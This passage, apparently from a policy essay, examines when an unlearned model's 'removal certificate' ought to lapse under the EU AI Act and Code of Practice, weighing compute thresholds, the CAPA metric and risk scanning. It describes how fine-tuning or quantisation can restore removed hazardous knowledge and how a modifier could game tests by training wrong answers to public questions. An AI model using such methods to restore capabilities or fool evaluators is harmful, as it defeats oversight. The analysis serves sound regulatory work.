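It is hard to know how large the margin should be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, requires providers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, people getting around the safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been. All of these apply to a removal certificate, but the Code gives no figure.

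A margin on the number of tokens covers only longer versions of the attacks the assessor tried, so a larger margin doesn't protect against a new kind of attack. An early version of TAR, for example, failed when the attacker fine-tuned on harmless text before the hazardous text.

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system can describe certain future changes in its first assessment, and those changes then don't count as substantial modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a similar approach for general-purpose models, which would involve calculating a bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. They say that no available technique can do this and that one is unlikely to appear soon. In deep learning, there is generally no guarantee that anyone can predict the effect of new data before seeing it, and they explicitly include fine-tuning and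 most unlearning methods in this.

I think this is the most serious objection to a measured budget. The budget records which attacks failed, but a smaller attack could still succeed. But the one-third criterion has the same weakness, and it isn't based on any measurement of the model.

### Comparing behaviour before and after

Pacchiardi and colleagues mainly ask when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. They suggest comparing the two models' behavior, either directly or through proxies that are easier to measure, and they leave the thresholds to policymakers. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

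Their preferred direct measure is a capability profile, which rates a model in four broad cognitive domains according to how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between the original profile C_o and the altered profile C_a is

d(C_o, C_a) = sum over the domains of |C_o,i − C_a,i|

This distance is useful when several people modify a model in turn, because the separate distances add up to the total if each modification affects a different domain or pushes the same domain in the same direction. Taking only the largest change in any one domain would lose this property.

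The study uses capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. It accepts that a model that improves at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. That is reasonable for the study's purpose but unsuitable for a removal certificate, because the hospital's model has recovered its knowledge of one subject and is otherwise much the same.

The second direct measure compares the models question by question, and an assessor can focus it on a single subject. It is called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA:

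κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To find c_obs, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages the totals over all questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that give the right answers the same average probabilities as these two. A score of 1 means both models always choose the same option with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than the unrelated models would.

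Pacchiardi and colleagues don't discuss how CAPA behaves when a model has lost the subject being tested, and the formula causes trouble there. Suppose the certified model is so ignorant of biology that it gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Then c_obs is 0.25 whatever the other model answers. If the shop's copy is just as ignorant, c_exp is

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 / 3 = 0.25

If the hospital's copy gives the right answers an average probability of 64%, c_exp is

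0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.36 / 3 = 0.25

Both copies score 0, so CAPA can't distinguish them. A version that uses only each model's chosen answer would avoid this, but a guessing model may change its guesses after almost any fine-tune, which would make the shop's copy look different too. For a removal certificate, checking whether accuracy on the removed subject has risen seems better.

That check takes little compute. At about 200 tokens per question, running WMDP's biology test takes less than a fifth of what the hospital used for fine-tuning. The public questions also leave out the most sensitive material, which weakens the argument that only a compute threshold avoids hazardous tests. If a certificate ended when the score rose by 5 percentage points, chance alone would seldom cause a rise that large. In the example with 1,000 companies, each would run a short test, and perhaps 50 to 60 would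 need a full reassessment.

### What behaviour tests miss

A low score on ordinary questions doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. A trigger based on such questions would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the eight unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison, although tampering restored most of the lost accuracy in seven of them.

A fine-tune could also make the removed knowledge easier to restore without raising the score. Lee and colleagues found that models with near-identical outputs can relearn at very different speeds. The shop might pass its test and sell a model whose removed knowledge the next customer could restore with a smaller run than before the fine-tune.

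Detecting this would require repeating the fine-tuning attacks on the modified model. Repeating Che and colleagues' single update would take less compute than having the model answer the WMDP questions. But a model that passed might still fail after fine-tuning that ran longer or used hazardous text, and a shop is unlikely to have anyone who can run those tests.

A company that modifies a model could also cheat to keep its certificate by training the model to answer the public questions wrongly. An inspector would find this harder to detect than a false token count, so the assessor would need to keep some questions private and run them itself.

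### Cheaper proxies for a change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues would prefer a proxy that doesn't require people who modify a model to test it. Their candidates are the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as how many parameters changed and by how much. Any of these could be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model.

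The text says that the amount of compute applies to every kind of alteration, but the accompanying table marks it as not applying to quantisation. The table makes more sense for a rule based on training compute.

Nor do they assume that any proxy works. For each method of modifying a model, they propose an experiment with five steps:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities systematically.
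3. Run the experiments on a range of models.
4. Measure how much each model's capability profile changes.
5. If the quantities predict the change well enough, translate the threshold for behaviour into a threshold for the proxy.

The study gives quantisation as an example. Researchers would round the weights of several older models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and see whether the number of bits predicts the change in capabilities. Since nobody could test every method, the study suggests that regulators start with the most popular ones, including LoRA, distillation and quantisation.

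This is a sensible way to look for a trigger, but it would need changes for unlearned models. According to the study, adding knowledge to a model is much harder than removing it, and a proxy should account for the direction of the change. That is usually true, but when a fine-tune restores hidden knowledge, the model appears to learn a subject after very little training. A threshold based on ordinary models would therefore be far too high for unlearned ones.

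None of the proposed proxies records what the data is about either. Variety doesn't show this, since the shop's conversations might be as varied as the hospital's texts. An experiment for removal certificates should include unlearned models, vary how closely the data relates to the removed subject, and measure accuracy on that subject instead of a broad profile. If the data's closeness to the subject predicted relearning well, modifiers could use one threshold for biology data and a higher one for everything else.

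### Compute combined with a review of risks

Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for deciding when a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act. They worked from the AI Office's consultation draft, which already contained the one-third figure.

They first consider requiring full tests after every fine-tune. This fits the Act's focus on risk, but many smaller companies couldn't manage it. They then consider treating small fine-tunes as insignificant, but reject this as technically wrong, mainly because of emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Emergent misalignment concerns behaviour rather than knowledge, but relearning supports the same conclusion.

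Hacker and Holweg's own test keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning". The scan draws on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. The modifier considers what might go wrong for each of the people the changed model could affect. If the scan shows a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider even if it used very little compute. A modifier that exceeds the compute threshold normally becomes a provider too, unless it has extensive evidence that the risk hasn't changed. They think a threshold as high as one third is justifiable only because the scan always accompanies it.

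Their examples concern what the new material would add to the model. Documents from a nuclear regulator might raise concern, while those from an ordinary company archive raise little. They consider well-curated industrial data generally safe for fine-tuning, and hate speech dangerous even in small amounts.

A hospital that applied this reasoning to its biology texts might well conclude that nothing was wrong, because the texts are harmless and the danger comes from knowledge still in the weights. Hacker and Holweg treat deliberately disabling a model's internal safeguards as a substantial modification regardless of how much compute it uses, but the hospital has disabled them without intending to or knowing it.

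If the certificate lists every removed subject, reviewers can ask whether the fine-tuning data concerns any of them, which solves much of this problem. The hospital would answer yes and the shop would answer no, without either running a test. This is probably the easiest way to distinguish them, but it would still miss cases where unrelated data accidentally restores removed knowledge.

A trigger based on the subject of the fine-tuning data is harder to check than a token count. The modifier reviews its own data and has a reason to say that none of it covers the removed subject, and two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a text on food safety counts as biology. Hacker and Holweg also recommend running the same tests on the original and modified models, which could settle doubtful cases. They suggest a voluntary repository of original models for these comparisons, and a certificate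 scheme would need something similar.

The hybrid trigger probably wouldn't catch the phone maker. Hacker and Holweg want a scan even for changes that don't alter the weights, such as new system prompts, so in principle a quantised copy needs one too. But the modifications they classify don't include quantisation, and a reviewer who didn't know that it can restore removed knowledge would have no reason to worry about it.

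### The Code of Practice's rule for updates

The Code of Practice ties reassessment to the reasons for thinking a model safe. A provider that signs the Code must write a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation has been "materially undermined".

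The Code gives several examples of such grounds: one of the listed conditions has come about, the model's capabilities have changed materially ("such as through further post-training"), a serious incident has occurred, or the way people use the model has changed. The provider also has to act if new research shows its original tests were unreliable or if much better tests become available. A removal certificate needs the same provision because extraction methods improve.

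If the provider deliberately changes the model and plans to release the new version, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment first. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, though there are exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting haven't changed.

The Code does let providers use training compute to decide when to run light, often automated tests. Providers must run these tests at set points during a model's life, which they may define by compute, time or stage of development. If the results look worrying, a fuller assessment follows. Staying below a compute threshold doesn't excuse a provider that has other reasons to think the model has changed.

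A removal certificate could borrow this structure. For a model unlearned with RMU, the foreseeable conditions would include fine-tuning on any biology text, so the hospital would know from the certificate that its plan would end the certification. The publisher's run would count as further training that might have changed the model materially. The assessor could add 4-bit copies to the list if it hadn't tested them. The shop could carry on without recertifying unless someone discovered that fine-tuning on customer-service data restored the removed knowledge.

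This rule also covers the developer's own training, which the one-third criterion leaves out, but it applies to few companies. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the Code's drafting describe it as voluntary in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A hospital that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model would almost certainly fall outside the rule, so the certificate itself would have to list the conditions that apply to the hospital.
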